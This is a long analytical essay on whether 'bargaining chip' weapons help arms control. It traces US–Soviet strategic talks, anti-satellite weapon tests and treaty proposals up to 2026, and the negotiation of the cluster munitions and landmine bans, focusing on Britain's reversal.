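A government that wants to trade a weapon away must persuade its rival that it will build the weapon if they reach no deal. Hayes explains that the programme therefore has to move steadily through research, testing and production, and officials have to insist in public that the country needs the weapon. If they admit that the programme exists only for bargaining, the rival can wait for them to give it up for nothing.

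A conditional promise, such as "We will deploy in four years unless you agree to limits," can make it easier for a state to threaten deployment and offer restraint at the same time. NATO made a similar promise in 1979. But it also insisted that it needed new missiles anyway, which made its threat more believable and its offer less believable.

The other difficulty is that a programme wins supporters as it grows, including people who come to believe their own public case for it. In *The bargaining chip theory* (Christian Science Monitor, December 1982), a participant in the arms talks of the 1970s recalled that supporters had described nearly every new long-range weapon of that decade as a bargaining chip. The United States deployed all of them in quantity except missile defence, the programme that Congress had been most reluctant to fund.

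Most of the bargains that the United States did strike fit this pattern. It gave up warships that Congress might not have finished, a missile defence that half the Senate had voted against, and the MX once the military no longer wanted it. The missiles in Europe are the main exception, because NATO had fought hard to deploy them and some Western officials regretted losing them. A rival may still have reason to make concessions over a weapon that its owner hardly wants, if it fears that the owner might build it after all. But the owner then gives up little, and it may have paid for years of work on something it would have cancelled anyway.

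SDI shows how hard it can be to trade away a weapon that has committed supporters. In September 1985 Gorbachev offered "radical reductions" in nuclear weapons if Reagan would abandon it, and the State Department wanted to make concessions. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) argued that no conceivable Soviet offer could justify giving it up. Reagan refused to trade it. The Soviet Union accepted deep cuts in START anyway, so Reagan's refusal lost him nothing in the final treaty, but he could not have known this when he turned down a large offer in 1985. The United States ended the programme in 1993 without putting any defences in space.

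Something similar happened with cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, which Moscow tried for years to limit. American officials decided the missile was "too valuable to trade away", and *Negotiating Primacy* counts the dispute among the main reasons START dragged on into the Bush administration. The treaty left the missiles out, apart from two declarations with no verification. Two months after signing it, the United States unilaterally withdrew the nuclear versions from everyday service.

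The most damaging of these refusals concerned MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and Cooper thinks they helped persuade Moscow to negotiate. But the United States tested and deployed them during the talks. Hayes argues that a ban was no longer possible after the American tests, because satellites can detect a test but can't count the warheads inside a missile. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from 1974, including on the SS-18. American planners spent the next decade worrying about the SS-18 and cited it as the reason for building the MX.

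### Does demanding equality defeat the purpose?

Hayes made a more general argument in 1974, when the United States was demanding equal forces in its talks with the Soviet Union while collecting bargaining chips. He thought this combination was enough to prevent any reduction in arms and would probably set off a new race.

Suppose two countries start with 1,000 missiles each and both insist on ending up equal. One starts building 200 more to trade away. The other won't give up 200 existing missiles in return, because that would leave it behind. Instead, it starts building 200 of its own, and the negotiators agree to cancel both sets. After years of talks and spending, each country has the 1,000 missiles it began with. If the talks fail, each has 1,200, and if the treaty covers only some of the new missiles, each has a number in between.

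Hayes shows that chips give neither country a reason to go below its starting point. That reason has to come from somewhere else, such as the cost of the weapons or a new leader. The argument still allows for reductions. The two countries could cancel the new missiles and then cut the old ones to 600 each, staying equal throughout. START did roughly this after a decade in which both sides had built new weapons, setting equal ceilings far below what either had.

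He also assumes that the two sides start out level, but in 1979 the Soviet Union had medium-range SS-20 missiles and NATO had nothing comparable. NATO's new missiles gave Moscow something to gain by going below its existing numbers, which a bargaining chip can't do between equals. The argument is therefore weakest where one side is arming to catch up, which is the situation Cooper believes the United States is in today. But the history of MIRVs supports the warning about weapons that a treaty leaves out.

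Hayes wanted governments to take modest steps on their own, such as retiring old bombers, and publicly challenge the other side to match them. Bush did this on a large scale in September 1991, when he withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from American forces around the world, and Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later. American restraint after 2010 brought no such response from Russia or China. The Soviet Union was close to collapse by 1991 and could no longer afford its arsenal, whereas Russia and China later wanted to expand theirs and had the money to do it.

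## Did satellite-destroying tests bring limits on them closer?

An anti-satellite weapon destroys or disables a satellite. A direct-ascent weapon is a missile that flies straight to its target from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. A co-orbital weapon goes into orbit first, then approaches the satellite and rams it, explodes or fires at it. Other weapons, which jam a satellite's signals, dazzle it with a laser or break into its computers, usually leave no debris. A missile that hits a satellite can break it into thousands of fragments, which move at several kilometres a second, so even a small fragment can disable another satellite, including one of the tester's own. Fragments in low orbits usually fall back within months or a few years, while those above about 800 kilometres can stay up for decades or longer. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts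 6,904 catalogued pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, with 2,773 still in orbit. According to Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban*, debris from a Chinese test hit a Russian satellite in 2013.

### A Soviet weapon and an American plan

In 1959 a missile launched from an American bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite. *ASAT Arms Control* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985), a study for Congress, calls this the first test of a weapon against a satellite. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on two Pacific islands to destroy satellites. The Soviet Union began testing a non-nuclear weapon in October 1968. The interceptor went into orbit, approached its target and exploded in a cloud of pellets. The Soviet Union stopped testing in December 1971, after seven tests.

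The United States retired the last of its nuclear anti-satellite system in 1975. Townsend, in *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban*, gives three reasons: the Soviet programme seemed to have largely stopped, a new American weapon would have gone against the spirit of the SALT agreements on long-range missiles, and it might have provoked Moscow into starting again. Moscow resumed testing anyway in February 1976.

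The Soviet tests may not be evidence against restraint, because the weapon may have been aimed at China rather than the United States. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, a study from the early 1980s, notes that Soviet tests followed Chinese satellite launches more often than coincidence would explain, and took place in orbits close to those of Chinese satellites. China had launched three satellites in the second half of 1975. If China was the target, US decisions about its own weapon would have had little effect on Soviet testing.

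The Soviet interceptor was also unreliable. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* reports that, by American estimates, about half the tests of the late 1970s failed. The weapon threatened only satellites in low orbits. Crews could attempt an interception only once in several days, because they had to wait for the target's orbit to pass over the launch site. An American general told the Senate that the interceptor had a "very questionable operational capability".

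Two days before leaving office in January 1977, President Ford ordered the development of a non-nuclear anti-satellite weapon and told his arms control agency to look for ways to limit such weapons. Jimmy Carter continued both efforts. In March he announced that he had proposed limits to Moscow, and that month the Pentagon said it was speeding up its military space programmes.

Carter's advisers disagreed about whether to ban anti-satellite weapons or build one. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed any ban. He argued that Soviet engineers already knew how to build the weapon and could quickly do so again, while the Americans had no comparable experience, and that a handful of hidden interceptors could do great damage because the United States relied on a small number of large satellites. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wanted a complete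 ban and no American weapon. In September 1977 Carter made a complete ban his goal. He allowed development of an American weapon to continue as insurance, but did not approve testing.

### What blocked the talks of 1978 and 1979

American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring. The Pentagon feared that a ban on all tests would preserve the Soviet lead. It wanted to prohibit only high-altitude tests, so that American engineers could try out a weapon against satellites in low orbit and Congress would keep paying for it. The cabinet eventually agreed to propose a one-year halt to all tests.

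Soviet negotiators wanted to be free to attack satellites that committed "hostile acts". On 17 May 1979 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador that this would "make the agreement hollow", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Either side could destroy a satellite and claim to have been the target of a hostile act. Vance offered to reaffirm the right of self-defence and to include procedures for consultation and withdrawal. By the end of May the two delegations had a compromise protecting satellites operated "in accordance with international law", but the Soviet side still wanted to spell out the exceptions.

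Moscow also refused to protect other countries' satellites, mainly because it did not want to protect China's. It also wanted limits on the American space shuttle, which was due to first fly within two years. The shuttle could approach and retrieve satellites, and the US Air Force planned to use it for military launches. Washington would not accept limits on it.

Sources disagree on whether Moscow rejected the proposed halt to testing. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* says it did, which is odd because the Soviet Union was not testing at the time. Wilson (1979) reported in the *Washington Post* in April 1979 that it had gone almost a year without a test. But Vance's telegram welcomed the Soviet reply to the proposal, and Townsend, using files declassified later, found that Moscow wanted the halt to cover shuttle flights too. So Moscow probably agreed to the halt, but on a condition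 the Americans would not meet.

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979 without an agreement on satellites. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended the chance of more talks under Carter, and Soviet tests resumed in April 1980. Townsend thinks the two sides could have agreed on the test halt and on whose satellites to protect, but that the "hostile acts" exception would have been much harder to settle.

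There is little sign that the American weapon gave Carter much leverage. Moscow had shown interest in talks in 1977, when the weapon was only a plan, and its delegates apparently never admitted to having an interceptor to give up. Of the American projects, they worried most about the shuttle, which NASA was not building as a weapon.

### Moscow offers to scrap its interceptor

In August 1981, four months after the US space shuttle's first flight, the Soviet Union sent the UN a draft treaty banning weapons stationed in orbit, including on reusable manned spacecraft. The draft would have let both countries keep their existing anti-satellite programmes. William Stearman, of the National Security Council staff, agreed with State Department analysts that the shuttle had probably prompted it. He wrote in a memo, now in the Reagan Library's *Science/Space, etc*, that the Soviets "characteristically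 seek arms control agreements when they see us forging ahead".

In August 1983 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, went much further, telling visiting American senators that he would scrap existing anti-satellite weapons and ban new ones. A second draft treaty included both commitments. Andropov also promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as other states did not do so. The wording was ambiguous because neither side kept its existing weapons in orbit, but the Soviet interceptor had already made its last test flight in June 1982.

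The American programme had also changed. The Air Force was about to flight-test a small missile that an F-15 would launch at high altitude to destroy a satellite by hitting it. President Reagan had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his proposed missile shield, in March 1983. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that American experts disagreed about Soviet motives. Some thought Moscow wanted to stop a technology in which the United States would excel, or to slow the missile shield. Others thought the Soviet offer was propaganda, since Reagan was not seeking limits and the offer made him look responsible for an arms race in space.

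American programmes probably moved the Soviet position, because the offer to scrap existing weapons came just as the Soviet lead was disappearing. It is harder to say which programme mattered most, though the F-15 missile may have worried the Soviets least. The 1983 draft also banned any military use of manned spacecraft, a provision aimed at the shuttle, and once broader arms talks opened in 1985 the Soviet delegation concentrated on the missile shield.

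The United States never found out how serious the Soviet offer was. In March 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it had found no further limits that would serve American interests. It said limits would be hard to verify and that the United States needed an anti-satellite weapon because Soviet satellites could help Soviet forces find targets. That June Moscow proposed talks and a mutual halt to testing. Washington agreed to talk but refused the halt and wanted to discuss nuclear missiles as well, so the talks never took place.

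### The 1985 test and the ban in Congress

On 13 September 1985 an F-15 pilot fired an anti-satellite missile at Solwind, an ageing American research satellite that was still sending back data about the Sun. The missile destroyed the satellite, and some of the debris stayed in orbit for more than fifteen years.

Congress had been trying to restrict the programme since 1983. At first it required the president to certify that he was negotiating in good faith before any test against an object in space. In 1984 the House of Representatives voted to forbid such tests unless the Soviet Union or another foreign power carried one out, but the Senate largely succeeded in weakening the conditions. In December 1985, three months after the Solwind test, Congress banned further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from its own. It renewed the ban in later years, and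 the Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988. Rising costs had also weakened the case for the missile. The Air Force had projected a cost of $3.6 billion, but congressional auditors reportedly warned that the total could pass $15 billion.

Both countries had stopped, and no state destroyed another satellite until 2007. This was the longest pause since such tests began, and it resulted from separate national decisions rather than a treaty. The Solwind test deserves little credit for it, since the House had voted for nearly the same rule a year earlier. The Soviet halt mattered more, because it let members of Congress argue that the United States could stop without falling behind. But neither country had promised to give up its weapons for good. In the early 1990s Russia suggested new talks on a ban, but the United States was not interested.

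### Four more tests

China and Russia had been campaigning at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva since 2002 for a treaty to keep weapons out of space. On 11 January 2007, China used a ground-launched missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites, about 860 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, and they make up most of the debris from satellite-destroying tests still in orbit. The Chinese government took nearly two weeks to confirm the test.

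In February 2008 Russia and China presented their draft treaty in Geneva, which would have banned placing weapons in space and using force against satellites. Critics objected that it left states free to build, test and stockpile missiles launched from the ground, the kind China had just used. The Soviet draft of 1981 had the same gap. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) reports that the United States has also objected that the draft does not adequately define a weapon in space and has no strong means of verification. These are fair criticisms, but the United States was opposed to a new treaty anyway.

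Later the same month, an American warship shot down a failing spy satellite. Officials said the satellite's toxic fuel could hurt people if it reached the ground. They chose to hit the satellite at about 250 kilometres, so the debris fell back quickly. But the missile was an ordinary missile-defence interceptor with modified software, which showed that a state with a good missile defence can also attack low satellites. Townsend thinks it is essentially impossible to tell missile-defence interceptors from anti-satellite weapons at low altitudes, and that a ban on possessing anti-satellite weapons is therefore unrealistic.

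The Chinese test brought some restraint. In 2007 the UN's space committee, which includes China, adopted voluntary guidelines against deliberately destroying satellites when the debris would be long-lasting. Its members had been working on the guidelines before the test. China has not destroyed a satellite since, although the United States says China tested the weapon again in 2014 without hitting one. China had learned to test the weapon without creating debris, so it could show this restraint without giving the weapon up.

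India destroyed one of its own satellites on 27 March 2019, at a height of about 280 kilometres. Some Indian commentators had argued for years that a future ban might favour countries that had already tested, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had favoured those with nuclear weapons before 1967. On the day of the test, India's foreign ministry said India expected to help draft future law on weapons in space as a power with proven technology. The prospect of a ban may have encouraged India to test before it could be shut out.

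Russia followed on 15 November 2021, hitting an old Soviet satellite at about 480 kilometres and creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, had to shelter in their capsules. Russia and China were still sponsoring the draft treaty, and two weeks earlier a UN committee had voted to set up a working group on threatening behaviour in space.

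### The American pledge

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles against satellites. Carter had proposed a test halt in 1978 and Moscow had proposed one in 1984, although The Verge Today reported that no country had ever called for a moratorium on such tests. The American pledge was new because the United States made it without waiting for other countries. It covered one kind of test and left the United States free to keep its missiles, develop new ones and test them without hitting a satellite.

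| | Weapons in orbit | Missiles launched from Earth | Existing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet draft, 1981 | Banned | Use banned, testing allowed | Kept |
| Soviet draft, 1983 | Banned | Banned | Destroyed |
| Russian-Chinese draft, 2008 | Banned | Use banned, testing allowed | Kept |
| American pledge, 2022 | Not covered | Destructive tests ended | Kept |

The pledge improved the American position at the UN. For years the United States had often been on the defensive in votes on space weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for an American-led resolution asking every state to make the same commitment. The resolution called the commitment an "urgent, initial measure". It is not legally binding, according to Foye and Rosa Hernández's *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (2022).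 China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Russian and Chinese diplomats objected that it restricted tests but not the weapons the United States already had or any it might put into orbit.

By the end of 2023, 37 countries, including the United States, had made the pledge, far fewer than the 155 that voted for the resolution. SpaceNews quoted a South Korean official who said that some of the resolution's other supporters needed time to review what a commitment would mean at home. China, Russia and India, the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite, have not made the pledge.

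The United States gave up little by making the pledge because it had already tested. It had hit satellites in 1985 and 2008, and it could go on improving the same interceptors by firing them at missiles. It also depends on satellites more than any other country, so it gains most from keeping orbits clear of debris. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that such tests bring little military gain and that a ban would serve every country active in space. If so, even a state that had never tested would have given up fairly little by making the pledge. But without the earlier tests, the Pentagon would have found the pledge harder to accept. It resisted a test ban in 1978 because it had no tested weapon of its own.

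Testing first did much less to make the American pledge credible. Unlike most of the other pledging countries, the United States was giving up something it could do. But other governments can believe the promise mainly because many countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, and they could catch a state that had never tested just as easily. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was harder to check but went further, since he gave up the weapons themselves.

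The response to the pledge also suggests that rivals may refuse limits even after they have caught up. In 1979 the United States was behind the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon feared that limits would lock it into second place. By 2022 the United States, Russia, China and India had all destroyed a satellite, so a test ban would not have left any of them without a tested weapon. China, Russia and India still refused it. Russia and China were more worried about American missile defences and weapons in orbit, which the pledge did not cover.

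### Weapons in orbit

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that they believed would carry a nuclear device. Such a weapon would damage satellites indiscriminately, as an American nuclear test above the Pacific did in 1962. The United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution calling on states not to develop or deploy nuclear weapons in space, according to Editorji's *US, Japan sponsor UN resolution to ban nuclear weapons in outer space*. Thirteen members voted for it on 24 April and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Russia, which denied having such a programme, then proposed a resolution against all weapons in space. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Security Council Rejects Russia-backed Resolution on Banning Weapons in Space* reported that the Council rejected it in May.

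The United States now plans to put weapons in orbit itself. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, since renamed Golden Dome, that would include interceptors based in space. These satellites would ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). The system could need thousands of them, because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every ninety minutes and only a few would be near a given launch site at any moment (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). Trump put the cost of the whole defence at $175 billion, and independent estimates run from $161 billion to $542 billion.

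An interceptor that can hit a missile might also hit a satellite, and the 2022 pledge does not apply to weapons fired from orbit. The 1972 treaty on missile defence would have banned interceptors in orbit, but the United States left it in 2002. China and Russia condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025. That autumn the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. A new UN working group on the subject spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing about procedure. It adopted an agenda in July, and Raju reports that its members planned to resume a year later.

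In August 2026 SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests for the interceptor programme, according to *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said companies were moving on to tests in space. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, relayed reports that the Pentagon wanted to complete the first space test by the end of the year. In September the United States disclosed that it already had weapons in orbit. On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We test weapons in space," according to *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026).

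In October 2026 China launched a missile from Earth and tried to shoot it down with a projectile fired from a satellite, according to people familiar with the test quoted by Reuters in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. The test reportedly left no dangerous debris. American officials regard the weapon as a threat to satellites as well as missiles, according to *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026).

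If these reports are right, China's conduct now contradicts its diplomacy more directly than it did in 2007. The draft treaty it proposed with Russia did not ban ground-launched missiles, so the earlier test broke none of its proposed rules. Firing a weapon from a satellite means first placing that weapon in orbit, which the draft would forbid. Chinese state media had described the satellite, Shiyan-33, as a platform for scientific experiments, much as Moscow had described its interceptors in the 1970s. A private company's photographs helped observers link the satellite to the test, but only afterwards. A treaty would probably need inspectors at launch sites to detect such a weapon before a test, and the draft provides for none.

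## Why did some owners of cluster munitions and landmines ban them while others stayed out?

The four states that have destroyed satellites have kept their anti-satellite missiles, but many owners of cluster munitions agreed to give up their weapons. Mines Action Canada (2026), a campaign group, reports that 42 governments have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and destroyed every stock they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits antipersonnel landmines (mines that go off when a person steps on or touches them), divided owners in much the same way.

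### How a bomblet becomes a landmine

The bomblets, or submunitions, of a cluster munition cover far more ground than an ordinary shell. One French artillery shell held 63 of them and covered 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, depending on range, according to UNIDIR. Armies want cluster munitions for attacking troops in the open, columns of vehicles, and guns whose exact position they don't know.

Each bomblet has a fuse that should fire on impact, but it may fail if the bomblet lands in mud, catches in branches or hits the ground at a shallow angle. Unexploded bomblets may explode years later, when a farmer's hoe strikes one or a child mistakes one for a toy. Children made up nearly half the casualties from leftover bomblets in 2023, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Phongsavath Manitong, who now heads an association of disabled people in Laos, lost an arm and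 his sight to a bomblet on his way home from school at 16, decades after American aircraft stopped bombing the country.

The dispute over newer weapons was about how many bomblets fail to explode. Engineers had added a self-destruct mechanism, a back-up that sets the bomblet off seconds later if the main fuse does not. Britain's M85 had one, and the weapon's defenders put its failure rate at 1 to 2 per cent. Britain had about 2.7 million M85s. Firing them all would have left some 27,000 live bomblets on the ground at a failure rate of 1 per cent, and some 274,000 at 10 per cent.

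### The road to Dublin

Norway owned cluster shells too, and suspended their use in 2006 before inviting other governments to Oslo. Forty-nine came in February 2007, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed the Oslo Declaration.

The organisers circulated their first full draft in Lima that May. They had taken most of it from the Mine Ban Treaty, so the draft started from a general prohibition, and an owner that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for an exception. In the CCW, the consensus forum in Geneva, an owner could block a restriction by withholding its agreement.

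Several owners inside the Oslo process, including Britain, Denmark, France and Germany, worked together as the "Like-minded". They wanted exceptions for newer weapons, time to replace old ones, and legal protection for soldiers serving alongside Americans. The argument turned bitter at the Wellington conference in February 2008, where, according to UNIDIR, Britain, Denmark and Germany complained to the organisers that campaign groups had taken over the process. None of them wanted to say so in public because it would have looked like avoiding scrutiny.

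The CCW was not a workable alternative for them. When its experts met in April 2008, their draft definition of cluster munitions was full of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and they had little interest in working on it. China and Russia were no more willing than before to accept strong humanitarian rules. The United States said it needed more time to finish reviewing its policy.

Ireland hosted the final negotiation and chose Dáithí O'Ceallaigh to chair it. He had spent much of his career on the Northern Ireland peace process and had recently been ambassador in London, so he knew the British establishment well, though he was not an arms control specialist. His team compiled a dossier of governments' views on each article. In Dublin, survivors of landmines and cluster munitions, some in wheelchairs or on crutches, sought out European ambassadors to argue about the text. The conference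 opened on 19 May 2008 with a 14-page draft, and 107 governments adopted the final treaty on 30 May.

### Britain's reversal

The political scientist Margarita Petrova reconstructed Britain's decisions in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), using 22 interviews and process tracing, a method that follows a decision step by step to see which possible causes were in place before each move. She found that in 2006 Britain regarded Norway's initiative on cluster munitions as "foolhardy" but went to Oslo to limit it from inside, much as it had joined the talks on napalm and landmines in the 1970s.

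Britain set out to keep two bomblets. Its artillery shells each carried 49 M85s, and its helicopter rockets each carried nine M73s. Officials argued that nine was too few for the rocket to count as a cluster munition.

The Oslo promise to ban weapons that cause "unacceptable harm" seemed to suit this plan, since it implied that some cluster munitions caused acceptable harm. But a government that endorsed the phrase had to show that its own weapon met that standard, and Britain's case for the M85 relied on the failure rate of 1 to 2 per cent. Israel had fired M85s with self-destruct mechanisms into southern Lebanon in 2006, and specialists who examined the strike sites found that about 10 per cent had failed. Tests usually take place on hard, level ground, while the bomblets in Lebanon fell among fields, orchards and houses.

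Britain could not easily claim that its own version was better, because it had made its shells under licence from an Israeli company, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. It could have disputed the count or rejected the test of acceptable harm, but campaigners had the Lebanese evidence at every meeting, and Britain had endorsed that test at Oslo. This was rhetorical entrapment, because the Ministry of Defence still wanted the weapon but had no arguments left that were consistent with what its government had said.

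By late 2007 the British government had secretly accepted that it would have to give up the M85, but it kept defending the weapon in the negotiations so that it would have a concession to trade. This tactic depended on other delegations not knowing that Britain had already accepted the loss.

The plan failed to save the M73. As the Dublin conference opened, several retired British commanders called in *The Times* for a ban that included both weapons. On 28 May, two days before the conference ended, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster munitions. According to the Monitor, the decision significantly influenced other countries' support for the text.

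Britain spent six months defending a weapon it no longer expected to keep. Using the weapon as a bargaining chip may have helped Britain with its remaining aim, a clause on joint operations with the United States. But several other American allies also wanted that clause, so Britain would probably have got it anyway.

### Testing the other explanations

Low military value only partly explains why Britain gave up its cluster munitions. A French review in 2007 concluded that most of France's own were not worth much, but Britain's M85 shells were nearly new, and the ministry kept them when it discarded its older types in March 2007. It could have discarded the M85 then too if the shells had been useless. However, the ministry could accept losing the M85 in private, so it did not think the country's defence depended on it.

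The stockpile figures support this. The M85 and M73 together made up only about 7 per cent of the 38.7 million bomblets that Britain later destroyed. Nearly three-quarters of the bomblets were in M26 rockets, which carried 644 each and which Britain had already withdrawn as "dumb" weapons. Britain had the stockpile destroyed in Germany, Italy and Norway for around £40 million, and finished five years before the treaty's deadline.

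American pressure can't explain Britain's reversal, because the United States opposed it. The change of prime minister is harder to rule out as a cause. Gordon Brown took office in June 2007, a few months before the government privately accepted that it would lose the M85, and he overruled the defence ministry's remaining objections in May 2008. Tony Blair might have held out longer. But Brown inherited the Oslo commitment, and without it he would have had no conference where he could announce the decision.

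Some officials may also have sincerely changed their minds when they saw the Lebanese evidence, but a government that believed the M85 was too dangerous to civilians would have had no good reason to keep defending it for another half year. Petrova pairs entrapment with "normative enticement", the appeal of getting credit for leading a moral cause. Enticement fits the last days better than the earlier months, because once the government had lost the M85, giving up the M73 as well turned a defeat into a success for the prime minister.

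Britain endorsed the Oslo Declaration and went on to ban cluster munitions, but some other governments that endorsed it did not. Finland took part in the Dublin negotiations but declined to sign the treaty. It has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, was outside NATO at the time and thought it might need the weapons to defend itself. Egypt never joined and is still listed among the countries that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Endorsing the declaration therefore put pressure on owners but did not ensure that they would join. The pressure worked on Britain because its government cared how others would judge it and could manage without the weapon.

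### What the owners kept

The Convention on Cluster Munitions defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. This definition determined which weapons owners could keep if they joined.

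| Weapon | Main owners seeking to keep it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M85, 49 to an artillery shell | Britain | Banned |
| M73, nine to a helicopter rocket | Britain | Banned |
| APACHE, a missile that drops heavy charges on runways | France | Allowed, because the charges exceed 20 kg |
| BONUS and SMArt 155, shells with two sensor-guided submunitions | France, Sweden, Germany | Allowed |

The M73 met the limit on the number of submunitions, which had been Britain's main argument for it, but it was too light and had no sensor. BONUS and SMArt 155 met every requirement. Their submunitions descend slowly, scan the ground for a vehicle and fire at it, and destroy themselves if they find none.

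At Wellington, Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist who had worked on tests of the M85, suggested that a weight limit could simplify the definition and close loopholes. French military advisers realised that it could also keep APACHE legal. French officials then opened private talks with Norwegian experts and campaigners, and later with the Norwegian government, which itself wanted to keep sensor-guided shells legal. France got its exemptions by finding a rule that the leader of the campaign could defend on humanitarian grounds. Britain had offered a reliability figure, which field evidence could overturn.

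Sensors can fail, and a treaty without the exemption for sensor-guided weapons would have been simpler to police. But the conditions are strict enough that the main American weapon of this type, a bomb that releases 40 sensor-guided charges, does not qualify. Whether the exemption weakened the treaty depends on whether France, Germany and Sweden would have signed without it, and nobody tested that.

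Negotiators disagreed about joint operations almost to the end of the conference. The draft prohibited helping anyone to use cluster munitions, which a British officer might do just by planning an air campaign with Americans. The United States was not in the talks, but it lobbied the governments that were. In April 2008 Richard Kidd, a State Department official, warned that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". In response, the negotiators added Article 21, which lets members take part in military operations with states that might use the weapon. It also obliges members to discourage that use, and forbids them to ask for it when they alone choose the munitions.

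Britain reads this permission broadly. Ministers told Parliament that British troops could "facilitate operations" in which a partner might use cluster munitions, and some members objected that this was a loophole in a law meant to eliminate the weapon. Yet the treaty also led Britain to ask the United States to remove its cluster munitions from British territory, and Britain announced in November 2010 that none were left.

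### The American refusals

In September 1994, President Bill Clinton called at the UN General Assembly for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel landmines. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes him as an early champion of a ban. When governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to finish the Mine Ban Treaty, American negotiators asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and for permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that American forces scatter around anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign.

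The United States argued that mines would slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, which is close to the border, until reinforcements arrived. But in 1996 fifteen retired senior American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. The British commanders' letter of 2008 made a similar case, and Britain reversed its position soon afterwards. No such reversal followed in the United States, which suggests that these letters did not decide the matter in either country.

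The different wording of the promises probably mattered more. Clinton had promised "eventual" elimination, without a date, so he could refuse the treaty and still say he was keeping his word. Britain had promised a group of governments a treaty by the end of 2008, and those governments would decide together what that meant. The American request was also harder for other countries to accept than France's. A rule about a submunition's weight and sensors applies to every country, whereas an exception for Korea would have encouraged other countries to ask for exceptions for their own dangerous borders.

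The United States then came close to doing what the treaty required. According to the Arms Control Association, it used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and gave more money for clearing mines than any other country. It transferred none until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. The association expects President Trump's new policy to further complicate efforts against mines.

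The United States never promised, even vaguely, to give up cluster munitions. Besides the problem of joint operations, the Pentagon argued that they were legitimate weapons with clear military uses, and that without them it would have to fire many more ordinary shells to hit the same targets. In July 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, it announced that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it had not found an adequate supply of replacements.

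The United States did seek an international restriction, supporting a draft CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The CCW works by consensus, and in November 2011 some 50 governments, most of them members of the Dublin treaty, blocked the draft because it would have given legal approval to weapons they had just banned. This protected the stricter standard, but it also stopped a weaker agreement that would have covered several of the largest owners. Russia, China and the United States remained under no specific limit on cluster munitions.

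### Shells for Ukraine

Since 2009 Congress has included a moratorium on exports of cluster munitions in each year's defence budget. President Joe Biden bypassed it with a legal power to send military aid that he judged vital to American security. On 7 July 2023 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, announced an $800 million package for Ukraine that included cluster shells, according to Ukrinform's *Pentagon announces new assistance package to Ukraine containing cluster munitions*. At least six more transfers followed by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026).

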